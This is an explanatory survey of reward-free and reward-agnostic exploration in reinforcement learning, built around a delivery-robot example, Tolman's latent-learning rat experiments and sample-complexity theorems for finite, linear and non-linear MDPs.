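# Exploring without a known task: reward-free exploration as preparation for unknown or changing objectives

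## Exploring before the task is known

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting in an environment and observing what follows. Usually a designer sets the agent's task first, and the agent explores only to do that task better. In reward-free exploration, the agent explores before it has a task, and the data it collects must be good enough for whatever task someone chooses later.

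Exploring before the task is known is useful when objectives change or nobody can write them down in advance. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) give the example of designers who adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want. Without reward-free exploration, these designers would have to collect new data after every adjustment. But an agent that already knows its task can explore less, because it can skip whatever the task does not need, and it avoids damaging the things it skips.

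### A delivery robot on its first day

Suppose a delivery robot is in an unfamiliar office building, with its charging dock by the front door. All of today's parcels go to the east wing, and nobody has asked for anything from the west wing.

Researchers usually model such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The robot's state is its position and what it carries, and its actions are moves, pick-ups and put-downs. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. For example, pushing the fire door might open it nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. If a low battery makes the robot slower, the state must include the battery's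 charge.

The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, such as 1 for putting a parcel down at the right desk and 0 for everything else. A task here is a reward function in a given building. When the task changes, the corridors and doors stay the same and only what earns reward changes.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. The robot works in episodes, each of which starts at the dock and lasts a fixed number of steps. Theorists write S for the number of states, A for the number of actions and H for the number of steps in an episode. They usually ask for a policy whose expected return is within a small tolerance ε of the best. The sample complexity is the number of episodes or steps of interaction that an agent needs to find such a policy.

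The robot knows none of the transition probabilities when it starts, so it must explore, which means acting in order to learn. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual dilemma. An agent that has seen only a little of its environment will make bad decisions, but it gives up immediate reward if it keeps exploring.

Random wandering is a poor way to explore. Suppose the robot must pass 20 junctions to reach an archive room, each with two turnings, and a wrong turn at any of them sends it back to the dock. If it chooses at random, it will reach the room about once in a million attempts. Good exploration has to be deliberate, so the designer must decide what it should aim at.

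### Three protocols

In task-directed exploration, the robot knows that today's parcels go to the east wing, and it seeks only information that it expects to improve those deliveries. It would explore the courtyard if a shortcut to the east wing might run through it, but it would ignore the west wing if no route through it could be shorter. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) warn in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent gathering data for one task may under-explore regions that matter only for other tasks.

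In reward-agnostic exploration, the building manager writes down, say, 12 delivery tasks in advance, some of them in the west wing, but the robot sees no rewards while it explores. After a set number of episodes, the manager reveals the tasks, and the robot must compute a good policy for each from the data it already has. Zhang and colleagues call this setting task-agnostic RL. In their version, the robot gets only a sampled reward for each step in its log, not the reward functions themselves, so it must estimate each task's rewards as well as the building's dynamics. Attaching a new task's rewards to old data in this way is called relabelling.

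Reward-free exploration does not use the list. In the protocol of Jin and colleagues, the agent again explores for some number of episodes without reward and then loses access to the environment, but the reward function can now be anything, including one an adversary designs to be as difficult as possible.

Having a list of possible tasks makes a large difference to exploration. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require the listed tasks to be independent of the data. Any log will contain some errors due to chance. For example, a robot may try a door four times, find it open each time, and overestimate how often it is open. A manager who wrote the list beforehand would put a reward behind that door only by accident, but someone who has read the log could do so on purpose. Reward-free data must support good planning even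 when rewards are chosen this way, which takes more episodes. Li and colleagues explain that this is possible because an agent that has learned the transition probabilities accurately enough can plan for any reward.

"Accurately enough" depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent every state and action that some policy could reach. A locked plant room that the robot could enter only once in a million episodes, even if it always tried, can add almost nothing to any policy's return. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state significant only if some policy reaches it with at least a chosen probability, and they require good coverage only of significant states.

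The term "reward-free" has a broad and a narrow sense. Amin and colleagues use it broadly, for every method that ignores the task's reward when choosing actions, including blind random movement. "Task-agnostic exploration" is a better term for this broad sense, and it also covers curiosity and novelty bonuses, which reward an agent for surprise or for visiting new places. These methods come with no guarantee about later tasks, whereas methods that are reward-free in the narrow sense do.

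Most of the theory also assumes that the environment resets after each episode. Jin and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all begin every episode from a fresh initial state. For the robot, this means that someone carries it back to the dock, repaired and recharged, whatever it did before. If it drives down a staircase, it loses only the rest of that episode, but in a real building the damage might be permanent. The safety case for task-directed exploration depends heavily on this difference.

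### Latent learning

Psychologists studied a version of the problem long before computer scientists did. In the 1920s one influential school held that learning consists of reward strengthening the link between a stimulus and a response. On this view, a rat that found no reward at the end of a maze should have learned little there. Blodgett reported evidence against this in 1929 and coined the term "latent learning". In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran the version of the experiment that became famous.

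They used three groups of hungry rats. One group found food at the end of the maze on every trial, and another never did. The remaining group found none for ten days and then, on the eleventh, found food. Swinging doors and curtains kept the rats from seeing more than a small part of the maze at a time. University of Central Florida's *Psych in Real Life*, an open teaching text, gives the average number of wrong turns per run:

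| Group | Trial 1 | Trial 11 | Trial 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food on every trial | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Food from trial 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| No food on any trial | 30 | 16 | 16 |

The rats in the middle row first found food at the end of trial 11, so trial 12 was their first chance to act on it. Their errors then fell from 16 to 5 in one trial, matching the rats that had been fed there from the start. Tolman concluded that they had built a "cognitive map" of the maze during the unrewarded runs and had lacked only a reason to use it.

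The result does not settle whether rats can learn without reward. The unfed rats had improved too, from 30 wrong turns to 16, so something was shaping their behaviour before any food appeared, and getting out of the maze may itself be a mild reward. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and counted among their persistent errors the claim that these experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. Some of the evidence for cognitive maps is also weak. In a later and different experiment of Tolman's, rats seemed to work out a shortcut, but *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of 46 attempts to repeat it, found that only a few reproduced the main effect. The meta-analysis does not overturn the wider case for cognitive maps.

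The 1930 design was also limited in what it could show about preparing for an unknown task, because the food stayed in one place. Exploration without a goal should have an advantage when the goal moves. By trial 12, both groups had run the maze equally often and were making equally few errors. The late-fed rats had caught up with the others but not overtaken them, and they had gone ten days without the food reward.

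Another kind of latent-learning experiment is closer to exploring without a known task. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, describe rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty and ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, the rats went to the food if hungry and the water if thirsty, so they were prepared for either of two possible tasks.

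Lampinen and colleagues define latent learning as learning information that is irrelevant to the present task but might be useful for a future one, and they argue that AI systems mostly fail at it. A language model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" may be unable to answer who taught Aristotle, although it answers easily when the sentence is in its context. In their experiments, they remedied this by retrieving the original experience and letting the model read it again. So an agent can collect the right data and still be unprepared for a new task if training keeps only what the old task required. The protocols above avoid this problem because the agent keeps its whole log and uses it to make a new plan for each reward.

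Some researchers have applied the term more directly to language models. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on mathematics problems, first without rewards and then with them. These models' average scores were 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than those of models trained with rewards throughout. The margins are small, and the models rewarded throughout did better on some individual tests. "Exploration" here also means something much narrower than it does for a robot exploring a building. The task was known from the start, and the models trained on their own unchecked answers to the kind of questions they would later face. The gain is interesting as a finding about training, but it is little evidence that exploration prepares a model for a task nobody has chosen yet.

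### What a look is worth

Decision theory has a measure for the worth of exploring. The value of information is the expected outcome of the best decision after learning something, minus the expected outcome of the best decision without it. If u is the outcome, a the action and x the finding, then

value of information = E over x of [max over a of E(u given a and x)] − max over a of E(u given a).

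Suppose the robot can deliver by the main corridor, for an outcome of 6, or try the courtyard. With probability 0.4 the courtyard door is open and the outcome is 10. Otherwise the robot has to turn back, and the outcome is 2. Without checking the door, the average outcome of trying the courtyard is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, so the robot should take the corridor. If it can check first, it takes the courtyard when the door is open and the corridor when it is not, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. This is 1.6 more than the corridor alone, so the robot should check if doing so lowers the outcome by less than 1.6.

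Now suppose the courtyard is worth only 5 even with the door open. The robot will take the corridor whatever it finds, so its expected outcome is 6 with or without the check, and the value of the information is zero. In general, if the same action is best after every possible finding, it was already the best action beforehand, so the two terms of the formula are equal and the value of the information is zero.

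The west wing is in this position today. Nothing in it bears on deliveries to the east wing, so a task-directed robot will not enter it if entering costs anything at all. The case for going in anyway has to come from tomorrow. Let q be the chance that a later task needs the west wing, and g the gain on that task from having inspected the wing in advance. Let c be the cost of the inspection and h the expected harm it does (a small h, unrelated to the H steps of an episode). The robot bears c and h for certain and collects g only with probability q, so that the inspection pays only if

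q × g > c + h.

Suppose g = 10, c = 1 and h = 0. At q = 0.05 the left side is 0.5, so the robot should stay out. At q = 0.3 the left side is 3, which exceeds the right side by 2, so the robot should inspect. An expected harm of h = 2.5, such as a 1-in-100 chance of a fall with a harm of 250, raises the right side to 3.5. The inspection is then not worthwhile even at q = 0.3, because the break-even chance has risen from 0.1 to 0.35.

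Whether early inspection is worthwhile depends heavily on g, the gain from inspecting the wing in advance rather than when the task arrives, and g is easy to overstate. Suppose the robot could inspect on the day, using the same 1 unit and losing another 2 to the delay. Early inspection then saves only 3 units, so at q = 0.3 its expected benefit is 0.9, less than the 1 unit it uses. Preparation is most valuable when the agent can't explore after the task arrives. Reward-agnostic and reward-free protocols impose this condition by cutting off access to the environment before revealing the task.

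An inspection can be worthwhile even when no single task would justify it, because it serves every later task that needs the wing. The left side is therefore a sum over tasks. Five possible tasks, each with a chance of 0.05 and a gain of 10, contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 2.5. This exceeds a cost of 1 with no harm.

All of this requires an estimate of q, which may be guesswork for objectives that nobody has thought of yet. Task-directed exploration in effect sets q to zero for every task but the present one. Because its guarantee has to hold for any reward it is later given, a reward-free explorer does not use q and inspects the west wing whether q is 0.05 or 0.3.

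## Theorems on the cost of preparing for every reward

Theorists have worked out how many episodes an algorithm needs to prepare for every possible reward, and how that compares with learning one known task. An upper bound is a number of episodes that is enough for a particular algorithm to succeed in every environment of a given size. A lower bound is a number of episodes below which every algorithm fails in at least one such environment. Any algorithm can fail by chance, so these guarantees hold with a high probability that the user chooses, such as 0.9.

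### Learning to reach every state

Jin and colleagues turn exploration without a reward into a long series of ordinary tasks that the agent sets itself. For the delivery robot, their algorithm works like this:

1. Pick a state and a moment, such as the archive room at the seventh step of an episode. Pay the robot 1 for being there at that moment and 0 for everything else.
2. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on this made-up reward for a set number of episodes, and save the policy from each one. Change the saved policies so that they choose an action at random on reaching the archive room at that moment.
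3. Do the same for every other state and moment, and put all the saved policies into one pool.
4. Draw policies from the pool at random, run each for one episode, and log what happens.
5. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting. If the robot pushed the fire door 50 times and it opened 44 times, the estimate is 0.88.
6. When someone supplies a real reward, compute a good policy for it in the estimated building.

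Under the made-up reward, a policy's expected return is its chance of being in the archive room at the seventh step. An algorithm that maximises return therefore learns to be there at that step as often as it can. Because the robot chooses its action at random on arrival, the log also covers every action it could take there.

The algorithm has to cover only significant states. Formally, for a threshold δ, a state s is significant at step t if

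max over policies π of P(π reaches s at step t) ≥ δ.

They set the threshold at δ = ε/(2SH²), so that the combinations of state and step below it are negligible even in total. There are S × H combinations. The robot reaches each insignificant one with a probability below δ, and it can earn at most H from there on. Knowing nothing about any of them therefore reduces the robot's expected reward by less than S × H × δ × H = ε/2. Suppose the building has 100 states, the robot has 4 actions, an episode has 10 steps and ε is 0.1. The threshold is then 5 in a million, and the locked plant room, at 1 in a million, falls below it.

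For significant states, the algorithm guarantees coverage. Let μ be the probability that a logged episode includes action a in state s at step t. Then for every policy π,

P(π takes action a in s at step t) / μ ≤ 2SAH.

The factors come from how the robot collects the log. In one episode out of SH, it draws a policy meant for this state and step. That policy reaches the state at that step at least half as often as the best policy could, and then picks action a one time in A. In the building with 100 states, the limit is 8,000, so if the best policy reaches the copy room in 8 episodes out of 10, the log contains each action there at least once per 10,000 episodes on average.

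If even the best policy reaches a room in only 1 episode out of 100, a learner with a shortfall of 0.01 might never reach it. Jin and colleagues therefore use an existing algorithm called EULER for the made-up tasks, because its shortfall shrinks when the best possible return is small.

With enough logged episodes, the return of every policy in the estimated building is within ε of its true return, for every reward at once. The estimated return may be ε too high for the chosen policy and ε too low for the best one, and an approximate planner may lose another ε, so the chosen policy's true return is at most 3ε below the best possible. The robot can plan for any number of rewards without collecting more data.

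Leaving out constants and logarithms, the whole procedure takes

H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε episodes.

The left-hand term counts the episodes used for logging, and the right-hand term counts those used to learn the pool of policies. Each of the SH made-up tasks takes about S²AH⁴/δ episodes, and substituting the value of δ gives a total of S⁴AH⁷/ε. Theorists call the 1/ε² term the leading term, because it dominates once ε is small enough, and the other the low-order term. Earlier methods needed more episodes. Jin and colleagues calculate that maximum-entropy exploration, which spreads visits as evenly as possible, would need a number of episodes that grows with S⁵.

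### Exploring with the reward set to zero

In the building with 100 states and 10 steps, this algorithm needs 1,000 separate learning runs before it collects any data for planning. UCBZero, an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, needs only one run. It is optimistic Q-learning with the reward set to zero.

Q-learning keeps a table that estimates, for every state, action and step, how much reward is still to come. After each action, it moves that action's entry towards the reward just received plus the highest entry at the next state. The optimistic version starts every entry at H, the maximum total reward in an episode, and adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n to each update, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. The estimates for unfamiliar actions therefore stay high until the agent has tried those actions often enough to correct them.

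UCBZero leaves out the reward and keeps the bonuses. Without reward, the true value of every action is zero, so each entry reflects only how little the robot has explored the action and whatever it leads to. The robot always takes the action with the highest entry, so it will walk down a familiar corridor if the rooms at the far end are still unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues prove that the robot keeps visiting every reachable state and trying every action there for as long as it explores.

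When the tasks arrive, the agent replays its log from the beginning once for each task, filling in that task's sampled rewards. It notes which policy it would have followed before each episode, and its final policy is a random choice among these. The proof shows that, with high probability, the error in a task's table is never larger than the matching entry in the zero-reward table. So once the entries at the charging dock are small, the robot is ready for every task on the list.

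The number of tasks, N, matters only because more tasks mean more chances of a misleading sample. The probability that an average over n visits is wrong by more than a given amount falls exponentially with n. To keep the total risk at 1 in 10, the agent can allow each task a risk of 1 in 10N, and the visits this takes grow only with log N. The full bound is

(log N + ι) × H⁵SA/ε²,

where ι is another logarithm, which depends on the size of the environment, the number of episodes and the accepted risk. In the building with 100 states, with ε and the risk both at 0.1, ι is about 33 if constants are left out. Twelve tasks add 2.5 to this, so preparing for 12 costs about 8% more than preparing for one. A million tasks add 14, or about 42%.

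Zhang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the log N when it receives only sampled rewards. In their hard example, the robot already knows the transition probabilities, and its actions don't affect where it goes next. It only has to learn which action gives the highest reward in each state, but for N tasks at once. So no finite number of episodes is enough for an unlimited number of tasks in this setting. Jin and colleagues can guarantee that their agent is prepared for any reward function because it receives each one in full.

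UCBZero's bound for a single task matches that of the ordinary version of the algorithm, which receives the reward while it explores. So knowing the task doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee for this kind of learner. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to exploit what it has learned only when the reward it earns during learning counts. Knowing the task can still greatly reduce the exploration needed in easier environments, and theorems about particular environments do show reductions.

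### Sharper bounds

Both of these algorithms need more episodes than necessary when episodes are long. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, brought the cost of readiness for any reward down to H⁴S²A/ε². Their algorithm, RF-UCRL, keeps an upper limit E on how wrong the estimated return of any policy could be under any reward. In slightly simplified form,

E(s, a) = min(H, H√(2β/n) + the average, over next states, of the largest E there).

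Here n is again the number of visits, and β sets the width of the safety margin. The reward does not appear because it is the same in the real and estimated buildings, so it cancels when one return is subtracted from the other. The robot always takes the action with the largest E, and it stops exploring when E at the dock falls to ε/2.

*Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Domingues and colleagues, 2020) then reached a bound of H³S²A/ε². Its bonuses shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n, which draws the agent more strongly towards places it has rarely visited.

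For a fixed set of tasks, Li and colleagues reduced the leading term to H³SA/ε². They look for the mixture of policies that maximises the sum of the logarithms of all the visit probabilities. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so the best mixture has a reasonable chance of visiting every place the robot could easily reach. When the tasks arrive, their planner penalises actions that the recorded data covers poorly, so the robot avoids routes that look good only by chance.

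To find this mixture, the agent must first learn roughly which states each policy reaches, and that takes many samples. The low-order term in the bound of Li and colleagues is H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, reduce it to H⁴S²A/ε. They run a single learning algorithm on an artificial reward that falls as visits accumulate, and they reuse earlier samples instead of collecting new ones for each target.

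*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) removes the low-order term, but its agent is given all N reward functions in advance and uses them while exploring. In each episode, the agent follows its current policy for one of the tasks, favouring tasks whose optimistic and cautious return estimates are still far apart.

The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives H³SA/ε² as the best possible sample complexity for one known task. Most of these results let the transition probabilities differ from step to step (the fire door might be stiffer late in an episode, for example), so the agent has H sets of probabilities to learn. The table leaves out constants and all logarithms except log N.

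| The agent must be ready for | Source | Leading term | Low-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known task | Steier | H³SA/ε² | none |
| N fixed tasks, known while exploring | Chen and Zhang | H³SA log N/ε² | none |
| N fixed tasks, unseen while exploring | Zhang and colleagues | H⁵SA log N/ε² | none |
| A moderate number of fixed tasks, unseen while exploring | Li and colleagues | H³SA/ε² | H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε |
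| A moderate number of fixed tasks, unseen while exploring | Ridel and Cohen | H³SA/ε² | H⁴S²A/ε |
| Any reward | Jin and colleagues | H⁵S²A/ε² | H⁷S⁴A/ε |
| Any reward | Kaufmann and colleagues | H⁴S²A/ε² | none |
| Any reward | Ménard and colleagues | H³S²A/ε² | none |
| Any reward (lower bound) | Ridel and Cohen | H³S²A/ε² | none |

"A moderate number" means at most some fixed power of S, A and H. Li and colleagues' algorithm also reaches H³S²A/ε² for any reward, and they reported that theorists widely expected this to be optimal. Ridel and Cohen proved that it is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

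Algorithms with the same bound can perform differently. Kaufmann and colleagues compared RF-UCRL with a related algorithm that has the same guarantee but is given the reward while exploring. The agent started in the middle of a chain of 31 positions, with a reward only at the right-hand end, and one move in ten went the wrong way. RF-UCRL explored the whole chain, while the related algorithm concentrated on the side with the reward, reduced its error faster and needed far fewer samples before it could stop. An agent that moved at random did not reach either end.

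### Where the extra factor S comes from

Preparing for any reward takes S times as much data as preparing for one task, because someone who has seen the data can choose a reward that exploits all of its errors together. Suppose a faulty lift takes the robot to one of 100 rooms, each with probability 0.01. After 10,000 rides, each room's count in the log will typically be off by about 8 from the expected 100.

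If the manager writes down a task beforehand that pays 1 in 50 particular rooms, many of these errors cancel, and the robot's estimate of its chance of being paid will typically be within about 0.004 of the true value, 0.5. But someone who has read the log can pay 1 in exactly the rooms that came up more often than expected. The errors then all add up, and the estimate is too high by about 0.04. Reducing this error tenfold, to 0.004, takes 100 times as many rides, a factor equal to the number of rooms, because errors shrink only with the square root of the number of rides.

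This kind of error does harm when it changes the robot's choice, for instance when a second lift is slightly better. Jin and colleagues build their lower bound from junctions like this, where each action leads to many places with nearly equal probabilities. They show that an agent that can plan well for exponentially many rewards must have learned almost the whole list of probabilities, which takes about SA/ε² episodes for one junction. They then place junctions at the ends of a branching corridor, with the number of junctions proportional to S. A reward can make any one of them decisive, so the agent has to learn them all, which gives the bound its other factor of S.

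Ridel and Cohen obtain a missing factor of H by letting the robot wait at the entrance while the probabilities at the junctions change. A reward can then require the robot to leave at a specific step, so the robot must learn every junction separately for each possible departure time.

The same difference appears in the algorithms' safety margins. UCBZero's squared bonus contains log N, whereas β in RF-UCRL contains a term proportional to S. Preparing for any reward is therefore about as hard as preparing for a fixed list of e^S tasks. Chen and Zhang prove a lower bound for N known rewards that grows with the smaller of log N and S. With 100 states, log N reaches S only at about 10⁴³ tasks.

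A fixed list of rewards can therefore be very long before it requires as much exploration as preparing for any reward. Suppose a designer will tune the robot's reward with five dials, each with 100 settings. This gives 10¹⁰ possible rewards, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 23. The designer can watch the robot and adjust the dials as often as necessary, because every setting was on the list before exploration began. The full factor S matters when the designer can set the reward freely in every state. With ten possible levels in each of 100 states, there are 10¹⁰⁰ rewards, and the logarithm is 230.

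The robot does not need to see the list either. If an unknown future task is chosen without looking at the data, preparing for it takes, to leading order, as much exploration as preparing for a task known from the start.

### The break-even number of tasks

In the building with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, one known task takes H³SA/ε² = 400,000/ε² episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. Preparing for any reward takes 40,000,000/ε². At ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum total reward in an episode, that is 40 million episodes for the known task and 4 billion for any reward.

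Preparation therefore saves episodes only after about 100 tasks, if the robot would otherwise explore from scratch for each one. Steier describes the extra factor S as upfront exploration that later tasks share. If only 20 tasks arrive, the robot will have used five times as many episodes as it needed.

Exploring from scratch is a weak alternative, though. A robot that kept its logs from earlier tasks would probably need less exploration for later ones, which would move the break-even point beyond 100 tasks. If the manager can list the tasks and let the robot use them, the method of Chen and Zhang prepares it for all 100 with log 100, or about 4.6, times as many episodes as one task needs. This comparison counts only episodes, not the value of being ready when a task arrives.

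### When the low-order terms dominate

At ordinary accuracies, the bounds in the table do not guarantee that a robot can prepare for a fixed set of unseen tasks in a hundredth of the episodes needed to prepare for any reward, although the leading terms differ by that factor. At ε = 0.1, Ridel and Cohen's leading term is 40 million episodes, but their low-order term is 4 billion, as many as the total needed to prepare for any reward.

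The saving grows gradually as ε falls below 1/H = 0.1. At ε = 0.01, the two terms add up to 44 billion episodes, compared with 400 billion for any reward, a ninefold saving. The terms are equal at ε = 1/(SH) = 0.001, where the saving is fiftyfold. The saving approaches the full factor of 100 only when ε is well below 0.001.

In Li and colleagues' bound, the leading term overtakes the low-order term only when ε is below 1/(SAH)³, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. At that accuracy, one task would take about 10²⁷ episodes. Their abstract states that ε must be "sufficiently small" but not how small. UCBZero has no low-order term, but its leading term is larger by a factor of H², which is also 100 here, so it saves no episodes in this building either.

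These thresholds may reflect the proofs more than the problem. Ridel and Cohen note a remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds at low accuracy, which a better algorithm might close. Chen and Zhang have already closed it for agents that know the rewards while exploring.

The missing constants and logarithms are large too. Kaufmann and colleagues' bound has a constant of about 840. Chen and Zhang's bound contains the fourth power of a logarithm, which comes to about 36,000 for 12 tasks in this building with ε and the risk of failure both at 0.1, far more than the factor of 100 under discussion. The bounds are a good guide to how the number of episodes grows with the size of the building, but not to how many episodes a robot should plan for. At one episode a minute, 4 billion episodes would take more than 7,000 years.

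### What the guarantees leave out

These bounds describe the hardest environment of a given size, and a real building may be much easier. The extra factor S arises at junctions where one action can lead almost anywhere. When the robot pushes the fire door, it either goes through or stays where it is, so it has only one probability to estimate, whatever reward is chosen afterwards. In a building made up of such doors, preparing for every reward should take only a little more exploration than learning one task, and the break-even point would come long before the hundredth task.

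The theorems also require a finite number of states that the agent can tell apart, and S can grow quickly. If the robot's state includes whether each of 20 parcels has reached its desk, 100 positions become about 100 million states. Other theorems cover large environments by assuming structure that lets the agent generalise from one state to another.

The guarantee allows only the reward to change between exploration and use. If builders move a wall after the robot has finished exploring, the estimated transitions are wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. A robot that explored again for each task would discover the moved wall.

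Finally, the theorems assume that every episode starts afresh, and they do not account for harm. If the robot can fall down the stairs, the foot of the stairs is probably a significant state. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues will then reward the robot for getting there, so that it learns to do so as reliably as possible, and will repeat this training for every step at which the robot could arrive.

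## Theorems on what is saved by knowing the task

If the robot in the 100-state building is only ever given one task, about 99% of the exploration needed to prepare for every reward was unnecessary. But most real environments have far too many states to list. If the robot's state includes a camera image, for example, the same state will probably never occur twice. The robot then has to generalise from states it has seen to new ones, and how much exploration it saves by knowing its task depends on how it generalises.

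### Features instead of states

The simplest way to generalise is linear function approximation. The designer describes each state and action by a list of d numbers, called features, and assumes that the quantities the agent must learn are weighted sums of them. In a linear MDP, this holds for both the transition probabilities and the reward:

P(s′ given s and a) = φ₁(s, a) μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) μ_d(s′)

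r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) θ₁ + … + φ_d(s, a) θ_d.

The agent knows the features φ but not μ, which describes the environment, or θ, which describes the task.

Suppose a robot is in a tower with a million rooms, each with a faulty lift. For each room and button, the lift's destination follows a known blend of ten fixed patterns, such as 70% of the first and 30% of the fourth. To plan for a task, the robot only needs to know how much reward to expect after each pattern. It therefore has to estimate ten numbers for each step of the episode, instead of one for every room and button, and a ride from any room helps it estimate them.

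This assumption is demanding because each corridor in an ordinary building leads to its own next room, so no short list of patterns covers every move. The designer then needs a separate feature for every pair of state and action, so d equals S × A.

### Uncertainty as a stand-in reward

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, designed a reward-free algorithm for linear MDPs. It measures the agent's uncertainty about an action as

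u(s, a) = β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)), up to a maximum of H.

Here Λ is a matrix that adds up the features of all earlier actions at the same step, and β sets the width of the safety margin. The uncertainty is small if the agent has often taken actions with similar features, even in other states. When each pair of state and action has its own feature, the formula becomes β/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has already tried that action in that state. This is nearly the same as the bonus in UCBZero.

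While it explores, the agent gives itself a stand-in reward of u/H for each action. After every episode, it fits a linear prediction of the stand-in reward still to come, adds u again to make the prediction optimistic, and follows the policy that looks best. Once someone supplies a real reward, the agent fits the same kind of prediction to that reward using the data it has.

The robot can earn the stand-in reward only where it is uncertain, and going there makes it less uncertain, so the reward gradually runs out. Wang and colleagues prove that after K episodes no policy can collect more than about √(d³H⁴/K) of it. For any real reward, the final policy's shortfall is at most about H times this amount, or √(d³H⁶/K). Setting the shortfall to ε gives

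K = d³H⁶/ε² episodes,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of states does not appear, and the same data serve for any number of rewards that are linear in the features.

### A worst case in which knowing the task saves little

Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, reduced this to

dH⁵(d + log(1/δ))/ε² + d⁴√d H⁶ log⁴(1/δ)/ε,

where δ is now the accepted risk of failure. For small ε, the bound is about d²H⁵/ε². Their algorithm groups the features by how easily the robot can reach them. If the robot can reach a group in only about one episode in 2ⁱ, the algorithm accepts an error there that is 2ⁱ times larger, because no policy will depend on that group often. Each sample then takes 2ⁱ times as many episodes to collect, but the robot needs 4ⁱ times fewer of them, so hard-to-reach places add little to the total.

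They also prove that an agent that knows the reward while exploring needs at least d²H²/ε² episodes in the hardest linear MDP. Both bounds grow with d², so linear MDPs have no counterpart to the factor S that separates the two problems in finite MDPs.

The lower bound comes from an environment that works like a machine with d dials, all of which affect the outcome. The squares of the dial settings must add up to 1. The machine's probability of success is one half plus the sum of each setting multiplied by that dial's hidden weight. The weights all have the same tiny size, but some are positive and some negative, and the best setting turns each dial in the direction that matches the sign of its weight.

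For mistakes to lower the success rate by about ε, each weight must be around ε/√d. Finding the sign of one such weight takes about d/ε² episodes with its dial fully turned. Turning one dial further means turning the others less, so learning all d signs takes about d²/ε² episodes. Knowing the task does not help, because the agent cannot ignore any dial.

The two problems are therefore about equally hard in linear MDPs because learning even one task can be very hard, not because preparing for every task has become easy. Treated as a linear MDP, the building with 100 states and 4 actions has d = 400, so d² is 160,000. This is larger than both of the matching factors for finite MDPs, which are SA = 400 for one task and S²A = 40,000 for any reward. The hardest linear MDPs with 400 features are harder than any such building, and for the buildings the hundredfold gap between one task and any reward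 remains.

The bounds also differ by a factor of H³, or 1,000 for an episode of ten steps. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect better proofs to close this gap, which does not exist in finite MDPs. The second term of their upper bound is larger than the first unless ε is very small. With ten features and ten steps, ε would have to be below about 0.0003, even before counting logarithms.

### Features that describe only the task

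Knowing the task can save a huge number of episodes when the features carry less information about the environment. Wang and colleagues also studied a weaker assumption, that only the best policy's expected return is linear in the features. They prove that a reward-free agent may then need about 2ᴴ episodes, which is about a billion when each episode has H = 30 steps.

In their example, the robot walks down a corridor that splits in two at every junction. Exactly one route leads to a special room, where one of two buttons is correct. Without a reward, the robot can't know which turnings to take, so it will probably miss the room unless it tries a large share of the routes. The reward function it receives later contains no information about which button is correct, so a robot that has never been in the room can only guess.

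An agent that receives rewards while exploring can learn from far fewer episodes. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm by Wen and Van Roy that needs only a polynomial number of episodes under the same assumption when actions have no random effects. Features that are good enough for learning one task may therefore be useless for preparing for others. To prepare for any task, the agent may need features that describe how the environment behaves.

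### Non-linear classes

Chen, Modi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL*, extended reward-free learning to more general predictors. Their agent starts with a large class of candidate value functions, each predicting how much reward is still to come. A correct candidate's current prediction must equal, on average, the next reward plus its prediction at the following step.

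An existing algorithm called OLIVE repeatedly picks the candidate that predicts the highest return, follows its policy, and discards all candidates that turn out to be inconsistent. The new algorithm, RFOLIVE, runs OLIVE with the reward set to zero, just as UCBZero runs Q-learning. Any candidate that predicts a large return must then be wrong, and the agent has to go where the error shows. It keeps the data from these visits and later uses them to test candidates for the real reward. This takes about

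(H⁷ d_F + H⁵ d_R) × D²/ε² episodes.

Here d_F measures the complexity of the class of value functions, and d_R measures the complexity of the set of possible rewards. D is roughly the number of situations that can each expose an error that the earlier ones did not. The comparable bound for a known reward has four fewer factors of H, partly because it scales rewards differently. Enlarging the set of possible rewards raises the bound only through d_R, which grows roughly with the logarithm of the set's size.

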